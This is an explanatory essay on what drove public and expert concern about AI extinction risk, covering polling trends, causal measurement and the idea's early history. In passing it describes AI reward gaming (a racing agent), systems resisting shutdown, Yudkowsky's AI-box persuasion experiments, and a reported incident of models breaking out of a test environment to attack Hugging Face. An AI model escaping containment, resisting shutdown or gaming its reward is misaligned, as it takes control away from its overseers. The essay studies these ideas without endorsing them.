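# What drove the growth of concern about AI risk, and how each source's influence can be measured

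## What is being explained, and what would count as a cause?

AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction, or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. In the early 2000s only a few writers worried about it. Now a large share of the public, many AI researchers and some governments do, and people disagree about how that happened.

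In November 2025 the White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic, and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaire donors (Roytburg 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Most of the donors he had in mind have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members prioritize AI risk, and the largest philanthropic funder of work on it, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025), is close to the movement.

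Others think people are simply reacting to what AI does. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman attributes the hostility to several causes that reinforce one another. In his account, AI companies predicted mass unemployment, partly to impress investors. Workers and consumers find it hard to refuse AI products, people don't want to live near data centres, trust in technology firms had collapsed before ChatGPT appeared, and people associate AI with a handful of very rich men. Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* emphasises electricity bills, jobs for young workers and the rising price of computers.

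Sacks and Krugman are both explaining dislike of AI in general, which is different from fear of extinction. A person can have either without the other. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's fears "are not the ones the billionaires talk about" and that they worry instead about cheating, bias and job loss. If he is right, warnings about extinction can hardly be the main cause of the general dislike, unless one worry leads to the other. Likewise, Krugman's list could be entirely correct without explaining the fear of extinction.

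That fear begins with an ordinary engineering problem, in which an AI system meets its stated goal in a way that nobody wanted. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes an agent trained to collect points in a racing game, which learned to circle around collecting them and never won the race. This does no harm in a game, but the worry concerns systems far more capable than people. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources, so such a system might resist shutdown and compete with people for what they need, even without malice. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than its makers could design still better machines, so people might fall behind very quickly. According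 to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats loss of control as possible if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Experts differ widely on how likely this is.

### Four outcomes that people confuse

"Concern about AI risk" can refer to at least four things.

Public awareness is whether people name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of human extinction. A pollster would ask an open question, such as "What might wipe out humanity?", and count the answers that mention AI.

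Public concern is how worried people say they are when asked about the risk. Because the question itself mentions the danger, people who have never thought about it can still report a lot of worry. Their answers also depend on the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones under every wording, but many people chose a middle answer when one was available (37% did in a recent Pew survey), which left fewer on the positive side. A percentage from a single poll is therefore a weak measure of the level of concern, though repeating the same question over several years can still show a trend.

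The third outcome is researchers' beliefs, which surveys usually record as probabilities. Answers to the same question can look quite different depending on whether the median or the mean is reported. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, but the mean was about 16% because a minority gave much higher figures.

Political action covers laws, official bodies, lawsuits and election spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a safety transparency law, among the early examples. Not all political action on AI concerns extinction. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported two events from the same October week, of which only the first is clearly relevant to existential risk. A new federal task force, the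 Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting and commissioned a report on risks that include control of AI models. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors.

A source of influence (a person, organisation, event or flow of money that someone says raised concern) may change one of these outcomes without changing the others. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The effort created a pipeline of people who found work in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Yet Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, still speaks of a "massive awareness gap with the public". Both accounts can be true, since the money may have changed what researchers and officials believed without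 most voters noticing.

Politics can also move in the opposite direction from the other outcomes. Brookings noted that governments featured AI safety prominently at their international conferences in 2023 and 2024, then turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. In September 2026, alarm was rising fast while Congress was deadlocked and President Donald Trump called the fear a hoax, but a month later the federal task force was at work.

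### The missing half of every causal claim

Let Y stand for any one of the four outcomes at a given date, for instance the share of adults who say in 2026 that AI might cause human extinction. The effect of a source on that outcome is

Y(with the source) − Y(without the source).

A source's but-for contribution is the actual level of concern minus the level there would have been without that source. A survey can measure the first. The second is a counterfactual in which the source is absent and everything it did not cause stays the same. Removing the donors, for example, also removes the organisations that only they would have funded, but it does not remove ChatGPT. If 40% of adults are worried and 34% would have been worried without the donors, the donors' but-for contribution is six percentage points.

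The second term can't be observed, because nobody can poll Americans in a version of 2026 where the donors kept their money. Anyone who makes a causal claim has to use a substitute for the missing number, and much of the argument over AI risk is about whether that substitute is a good one. Sacks used China, where far more people than in the United States think AI's benefits outweigh its harms. His comparison works only if Chinese opinion is a good estimate of what Americans would think if the donors had never spent anything.

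A better substitute for Y(without) is the same people's answers beforehand, though a small study shows its limits. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk and argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterwards. Using the earlier answers as Y(without) is fairly reasonable over roughly an hour, since not much else could have changed minds in the room. But there was no comparison group that sat through a different talk, about half the audience did not complete both surveys, and some people may have felt pressure to report more worry. We also can't tell from a survey taken on the way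 out how long the change lasted. Over ten years, a before-and-after comparison is close to worthless by itself, because so much else has changed.

The average also obscures a difference between newcomers and experts. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that such talks reassure experts, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that an argument that persuades newcomers will also persuade researchers.

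The same study can illustrate a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them look linked. After the talk, 96% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters had agreed with the same sentence. The talk can explain at most three points of that 26-point difference, because 93% of the audience already agreed before Soares began. People interested in AI risk are more likely to come to a lecture on it and more likely to be worried already. Three years of AI progress also separate the two surveys.

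The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is an obvious possible confounder. It could have attracted donations, campaigners and journalists, and also frightened people directly. Spending and concern would then rise together even if the spending had no effect.

### More concern, or the same concern sooner

A source can raise the level that concern eventually reaches, or it can make a rise happen earlier than it otherwise would have. The two effects may look identical on any single date.

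In a hypothetical example, the share of people who are worried is 20% in 2020, grows by five percentage points a year and levels off at 60% in 2028. Without a certain campaign, the same growth would have started two years later. The share in 2024 would then have been 30% instead of 40%, so the campaign's contribution that year is ten points. By 2030 the share would have been 60% either way, so the contribution is zero. Without a second, different campaign, the share would have been ten points lower in 2024 and would have stopped permanently at 50%. That campaign's contribution is ten points in both 2024 and 2030.

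More generally, if C(t) is the level of concern in year t, a source that only brought the whole rise forward by d years contributed C(t) − C(t − d) in that year. This contribution is large while concern is climbing steeply and disappears once concern levels off. It is therefore hardest to tell whether a source only hastened the rise or added concern that would not otherwise have arisen in the middle of a steep rise, which is when people most want an estimate.

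The idea's history gives some reason to suspect timing effects. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence in 1993, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned about loss of control in 2014, together with the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. If they reached the idea independently, it might only have been delayed had any one of them stayed silent. This inference is shaky, though, because the later writers could have taken the idea from the earlier ones.

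Timing can still matter a great deal. If a campaign makes concern rise two years earlier than it otherwise would, and a legislature passes a law in those two years that stays in force, the campaign has a lasting effect on political action even though its effect on concern was temporary.

### Starting a chain and passing a message on

People also use "cause" both for whoever starts a chain of events and for those who carry the message along it. The alarm of September 2026 shows how hard it can be to find the start. Hallas (2026), *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, traces the new push for AI reform to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "opened the floodgates"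 when he called on AI companies to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI then echoed him. The same story traces the mounting worry to OpenAI's disclosure some weeks earlier that experimental models had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store code. Sacks looked for a cause behind the resignation itself, and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" it.

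The but-for test applies to each link separately. If one newspaper had ignored Amodei's appeal, its readers would have heard of it elsewhere, so that paper probably contributed almost nothing. The press as a whole contributed more, because without any coverage few people would have known what Amodei said. The first event in a chain doesn't necessarily contribute much. If Coxon had stayed at Anthropic, the break-out and Amodei's appeal might have produced much the same alarm within days.

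### The candidate sources

Six kinds of source come up again and again in people's explanations:

- early writers such as Good, Vinge and Bostrom, who set out the argument before the technology existed
- donors, among them the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn of Skype
- campaigners, including ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to "pause giant AI experiments"
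- researchers and company leaders who issue warnings, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, or OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" (the quotation comes from an advocates' paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025))
- the media, from newspapers to online video
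- the technology itself, with its visible progress and its incidents.

The categories overlap. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of other researchers and industry leaders. Pollsters then put the same sentence to the public. One could count the statement's influence under campaigners, researchers or company leaders, but counting it under all three would count the same effect three times.

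### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Even if Sacks were right about the money, it would not follow that AI is safe. As Adelstein told Roytburg, rich people may share the worry, but that "isn't an argument against it". Judging a claim false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

The origins of a person's concern about AI have some bearing on what that person should believe. Someone who fears AI only because experts warned of it loses a reason for the fear on learning that the experts would have said the same whatever the facts. But this is not a reason to think AI is harmless, and any other evidence about the risk is unaffected. Similarly, Krugman suspects that company leaders played up AI's destructive power to raise money. If he is right, their predictions deserve less weight as testimony, but that would not settle what AI will do.

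People whose worry comes entirely from watching AI systems misbehave, and not from donors or campaigns, can still be wrong about the risk of extinction.

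## How much has concern grown, and among whom?

Any explanation of the concern has to fit how much it grew and when, but there is little data on either. Our World in Data, a website that collects long-run statistics, calls comparable long-run data on AI opinion rare because most surveys cover only one point in time. Two American survey series and one British series repeat the same question about extinction.

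### Unprompted awareness

Awareness has risen the most. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of such risks, has asked Americans to list three events that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts people as aware if they list AI, including answers such as "robots" or "computers" but not "technology". The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in summer 2026, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

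Percentages from small surveys move by chance, so the last step needs checking. With 300 respondents in each wave, the standard error of the rise from 24% to 34% is

√(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 10 ± 7.2, or roughly 3 to 17 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole of the last rise, but the true rise could be quite small or very large. The same calculation for the full period since December 2022 gives 27 ± 6 points. The small step in the year to April 2024 (3 ± 5.5) could be pure chance.

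The Observatory also thinks awareness is growing faster, though it calls this more speculative. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025. If the latest survey came eight months later, the pace since then has been about 1.25 points a month. The difference between the two rates has a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 1.9 points a month, so a constant pace would fit the data too.

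These calculations assume that every wave had 300 respondents, but the Observatory gives that number only for its method as a whole, not for each wave. If the last two waves had 200 respondents each, the interval for the latest rise would widen to about 1 to 19 points. Weighting could also widen the interval, because pollsters usually count some respondents more than others to make the sample match the population, and this adds noise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 2.7 points, but after weighting the margin was 3.5. Weighting that heavy would also widen the Observatory's interval to about 1 to 19 points.

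The other weakness, which no formula covers, is where the respondents come from. The Observatory recruits them through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and they may spend more time online and hear more about AI than the average American. Another poll hints at this bias. In August 2025 YouGov (2025), a polling firm with its own online panel, showed 1,128 adults a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. Only 16% picked robots or AI. The list ought to produce a higher figure than an open question, because recognizing an answer is easier than thinking of it, yet the Observatory's open question got 24% four months later. Awareness might have jumped in between, or Prolific's members might be unusually alert to AI. If their bias is stable, the trend is still informative even though the level is wrong. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34%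 very meaningful on its own. Otto, who wrote up the 24% wave for the group, called the method rough and noted that some participants don't take every question seriously.

Because people could give only three answers, somebody who knows the argument about AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are more likely would also count as unaware. The share naming AI can therefore rise either because people worry more about AI or because they worry less about another danger. In YouGov's list, 56% of Democrats picked climate change and 12% picked AI, while 12% of Republicans picked climate change and 18% picked AI. Democrats may have picked AI less often because climate change took up one of their three answers.

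### Concern when a pollster asks

YouGov has also repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI...* (2023) reports the first wave, and YouGov asked again that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the late-2024 result, YouGov (2025) reports two from 2025, and YouGov (2026) reports one from spring 2026.

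| Date | Respondents | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell by ten points and then recovered. With waves of about 1,100 people, chance is an unlikely explanation for a change of more than roughly five points, so both the fall and the recovery are probably real. The level in spring 2026 is indistinguishable from the level three years earlier. Over nearly the same period, the Observatory's figure doubled from 12% to 24%. More people were thinking of AI unprompted, but the share who expressed worry when a pollster raised the subject was about the same as at the start.

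YouGov's series began several months after the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show how concern changed around the release. A Pew Research Center (2026) question can, although it is about AI in daily life, not extinction. The share of Americans more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 (when the wording was slightly different), 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. It has changed little since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

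Overall concern can stay flat while concern rises within particular groups or about particular issues. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among young adults has kept rising. Americans have also grown more worried about work, with 71% telling Pew in June 2026 that AI would lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% two years earlier. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found a larger increase on a similar question, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

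### Who is concerned

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, fear of extinction hardly varied with age, sex or education. It was 45% among men and 46% among women, and 43% among people under 30 and 44% among those over 65. The share in the most worried category varied more by race and ethnicity, at 27% of Hispanic, 25% of Black and 14% of white respondents. The Hispanic and Black groups each had fewer than 160 respondents, so their figures are imprecise.

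In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of regular AI users were at least somewhat concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used it. This doesn't show that using AI causes the fear, since people who follow the technology closely are likely both to use it and to have heard the warnings. Yet in June 2025, about half of weekly users expected AI to benefit society, roughly twice the share among Americans as a whole. This is another reason to distinguish fear of extinction from dislike of AI.

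Worry about AI ending humanity has grown among liberals but not among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the 19-point rise among liberals, since even a sample of only 300 liberals would have a margin of error of about seven points after weighting.

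Much of the gap may have opened late. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats, 48% of Republicans and 38% of independents were concerned. The difference between the two parties is well within the margin of error for groups of that size. Party and ideology are different measures, so the comparison with September isn't exact. On Pew's broader question, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021. The two parties drew level at about 50% in June 2025, according to a Pew text reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In the most recent poll to ask about AI's risks in general, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call the risks very serious.

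### Why the autumn 2026 polls don't extend the trend

Several pollsters asked about human survival during the alarm of September 2026, and their numbers are much higher than YouGov's spring figure. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in which 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, a much less severe outcome than extinction.

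The 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September is not a reliable measure of how much concern grew, because the polls asked different questions. YouGov asked whether AI *will cause the end* of the human race, and Quinnipiac asked whether it *could potentially threaten* survival. Many people could answer yes to the second question and no to the first. The answer options also differed. YouGov had a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises its figure to 55% (45 divided by 82), so the extra option alone might account for ten of the 28 points. The other 18 could reflect the wording, the different samples, a real change of opinion or some mixture, and these two polls aren't enough to tell how much each contributed.

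The effect of the question is clearer when the pollster is the same and the dates are close. In June 2025, 43% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about AI ending humanity. Seven weeks later, 16% picked it as one of the three likeliest causes of extinction. The change of question explains this gap better than a collapse in concern does. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned, slightly fewer than the 45% who were concerned about AI in the spring. Since AI is a technology, at least as many people should be concerned about the broader danger. The difference is small enough to be chance, but mentioning AI may also bring to mind a fear that the word "technology" does not.

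"Concerned" is ambiguous. Someone may think extinction very unlikely and still call themselves concerned because it would be so terrible. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters that asked about likelihood instead. In that poll, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Quinnipiac's 73% may also include people thinking of misuse. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously.

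Quinnipiac did repeat one question, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% of Americans thought it would, which the pollster described as little changed from March. The break-outs by AI agents and warnings from company leaders in between barely changed people's expectations for their own lives, though the question didn't measure fears about human survival.

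### AI researchers

Only a few surveys of experts have repeated their questions. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It received 352, 738 and 2,778 responses, at response rates of 21%, 17% and 15%. In all three years, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. If the respondents were typical, researchers' views changed far less than the public's over this period, which includes the release of ChatGPT.

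However, more than four in five of the researchers didn't answer. Those who find the subject interesting or alarming may have been more willing to reply, which could bias every wave in the same direction. The median can also stay at 5% while the minority with much higher estimates grows. All three surveys were done before the incidents of 2026.

A large survey by University College London seems to contradict these results. Researchers in more than 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control (whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human direction). Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and hype about AI (5.1%) all came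 up more often. The share for existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

Karanam concludes that researchers mostly aren't concerned, which is a stronger claim than the survey question supports. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about misinformation, which is already happening, and would then write about misinformation. The London survey measured what comes to mind first, while AI Impacts raised the possibility of disaster and asked people how likely it was. The two results are compatible, and they differ much as the Observatory's and YouGov's results for the public do.

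### Outside the United States

Britain has the longest series of polls on human extinction. YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes and let them choose up to three. Robots or AI were chosen by 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. The share had risen to 17% by mid-2023, and no other cause on the list had gained in the 15 months since the previous poll, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial...* (2023). The 2023 poll came just after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and about half a year after ChatGPT's release.

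In the same British surveys, the share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023. Nearly half of that increase came before ChatGPT, which suggests that concern was already growing, although the share choosing AI as a likely cause of extinction barely rose in those years.

Concern is also high in Britain when people are asked about it directly. In a later YouGov poll, 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity. The only comparison with continental Europe is of general attitudes. A survey of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries, described in Social Europe, found that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in the continental countries. An explanation based only on American events or donors would have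 to account for Britain's similar figures, perhaps through shared media.

### What an explanation has to fit

Concern grew in two bursts. Pew's measure, the Observatory's and the British list all rose between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. A lull followed, and YouGov's American figure fell by ten points before a second rise began in 2025 and continued into 2026. A source that pushed steadily in one direction, as a growing stream of donations might, does not by itself explain why concern fell during 2024. Something else would need to have offset it, or the novelty of ChatGPT would need to have worn off.

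The second rise was also uneven, with concern growing among liberals but not conservatives. Its cause therefore did not reach and persuade both groups equally. Either liberals heard more of the warnings, or both groups heard the same warnings and reacted differently, perhaps because of who was giving them and who was dismissing them.

More people express concern about AI when asked about it than name it unprompted. In April 2023, 46% already expressed concern to YouGov, while 12% named AI to the Observatory. The samples differ, so the 34-point gap is approximate, but it is far too large to be sampling error. Many people were therefore already willing to say they were worried, and the sources active between 2023 and early 2026 had their clearest effect on how readily AI came to mind. A campaign or news story that reminds people of a fear they would already have admitted to could raise the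 Observatory's figure a great deal and leave YouGov's almost unchanged.

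## How did the worry spread from a few writers to AI laboratories before 2022?

Founders of AI laboratories worried about AI risk years before most of the public did. Elon Musk and Sam Altman warned in 2014 and 2015 that AI might wipe out humanity, and they launched OpenAI at the end of 2015. In 2016, few people in Britain picked AI as a likely cause of human extinction, and hardly more did in early 2022.

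The worry reached the founders of AI laboratories through a few books, email lists, meetings and institutes, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others. The best evidence is a person's own statement, made at the time, that a book or conversation changed their mind. A citation shows only that one writer knew of another's work, and a resemblance between two arguments shows even less, since people can reach the same idea separately.

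### Early warnings that founded nothing

Writers imagined machines displacing people long before computers existed. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would eventually supplant humans, and in the 1920 play *R.U.R.* a robot rebellion ends in human extinction. Scientists took up the subject after the Second World War. In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing treated thinking machines as a serious prospect, though he admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" (Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*).

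The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a clearer warning in a 1960 essay. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes his fear that, as machines grew more capable, the catastrophe of "the dominance of the machine" would come "nearer and nearer". Five years later, I. J. Good described his intelligence explosion and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He added, in half a sentence, the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of the later field is about that condition.

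Nobody has shown why these warnings had so little effect at the time. One plausible reason is that the machines didn't arrive when predicted. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes Good's guess from 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means about 13 to 30 years, or 1989 at the latest. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted at about the same time that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. People who had seen such forecasts fail had less reason to take the accompanying warnings seriously.

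Another possible reason is that nobody built an organisation around the idea. In a 1979 book of interviews, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the difficulty of controlling machines cleverer than people, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, a community-made chronology, but he founded no institute to work on it. The two explanations are hard to separate, because slow progress also makes recruiting staff and donors harder. But the first lasting organisation dates from 2000, when AI was still weak, so impressive machines evidently weren't needed to start one, although they may have been needed before AI researchers would listen to it.

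### From an email list to an Oxford institute

Vernor Vinge revived Good's argument in a 1993 talk to NASA, citing Good and warning that the result could be "physical extinction of the human race". In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy brought similar fears to *Wired* readers in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote about the same prospect with enthusiasm, and his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* became a bestseller.

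Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its original purpose was to build a self-improving AI, which Yudkowsky hoped to make "Friendly", meaning benevolent towards people. The institute gradually turned from building such a machine to preventing a disaster. Burden et al. say the date of this change is unclear, while the chronology lists a new mission statement in 2007. The institute's link to the earlier writers is well documented. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, cites Good, Vinge and Kurzweil in its opening lines.

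Much of the early discussion took place online. In the 1990s Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom belonged to the Extropians, an internet community of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits. In 2002 Yudkowsky began role-playing experiments in which he acted as a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. The first three gatekeepers gave in. One of them, Carl Shulman, later co-wrote the institute's paper on catastrophic risk. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote for the economist Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, and those posts became the basis of the forum LessWrong.

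Bostrom brought the subject into a university by founding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with a small part of a large gift from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, repeats a story that Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, but warns that the details are hazy and that Bostrom remembers no single turning point. The first grant paid for a few people for three years, during which the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom also co-edited a 2008 book on global catastrophes that included a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky, and the two later wrote a paper together.

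### What AI researchers thought in 2009

Prominent AI researchers considered these ideas in 2009 and mostly rejected them. Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel that met that February at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

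Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. One of the panel's three subgroups suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. The panel still saw value in research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion. According to Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, one account suggests that participants took the eventual arrival of human-level AI for granted. If so, they were more skeptical about an intelligence explosion and loss of control than about whether human-level AI would be built.

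The interim report also records that some panelists thought non-experts had created a sense of urgency. It cites Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of the same name as the example. Kurzweil's optimistic bestseller may therefore have done more than the pessimists' papers to put loss of control on the agenda of AI researchers, even though they dismissed it.

Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, described a change of mood among AI researchers in slides that look back on the panel "5 years later". In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman gave as the main reason that machines had finally begun to see and hear. Many older AI techniques had assumed that someone would supply perceptual information, and researchers could now combine them with working perception. He also listed deep learning, which took off in 2012, and heavy commercial investment. This is his own impression, and he didn't survey his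 colleagues. But he had helped write the sceptical report, and he attributed the change mainly to the technology, without crediting any book or campaign.

### The book, the celebrities and the open letter

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, in the middle of this change. It collected arguments that had been scattered across papers and forums, including the claim that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Ough reports that Bostrom was writing about catastrophic risks in general when the chapter on AI became the main subject, while machine learning was advancing and his institute was shifting its attention to it. AI progress therefore confounds estimates of the book's influence, because it affected both Bostrom's choice of subject and his readers' willingness to believe him.

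Other prominent warnings came shortly before *Superintelligence*. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had raised the issue on a conference panel in 2013, and his article with Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark appeared in April 2014, a few months before the book. Musk, by contrast, publicly recommended the book when he warned that "We need to be super careful with AI", and in October he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Bill Gates also praised the book, and in January 2015 he said he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned.

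That month the Future of Life Institute, founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people worried about long-term risks. It also published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Many leading AI researchers signed, but the letter's wording was mild enough that someone could sign without believing that AI might cause extinction. The signatures are good evidence that AI safety had become a respectable topic, but they are a poor measure of how many researchers shared Bostrom's fear.

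People close to the events disagreed about how far opinion had moved. MIRI (2015) wrote that long-term questions about AI had been absent from mainstream discussion a year earlier and that the year had exceeded many people's expectations. But Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, complained that many senior intellectuals were still unaware of the work. Altman's *Technology predictions* ends a list of famously wrong forecasts with the view that superhuman machine intelligence is ridiculous, which he attributed to "Many otherwise smart people, 2015". Ng, who had been on the Asilomar panel, compared concern about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

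The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gave machine-learning researchers problems they could work on without accepting any forecast of doom. Its authors, several of them at Google and OpenAI, described five:

- an AI system damages things its goal doesn't mention
- it finds a way to earn its reward without doing the intended task
- people can't check enough of its work to supervise it properly
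- it does something dangerous while trying out new actions
- it fails when conditions differ from those it trained on.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, treat the paper as a technical version of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's concerns. For example, they connect side effects to Bostrom's paper-clip machine and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive AI. Personal ties are better evidence of influence than these resemblances, because engineers could have run into the same problems without reading either man. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, spent time at Bostrom's institute, according to Ough.

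### The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

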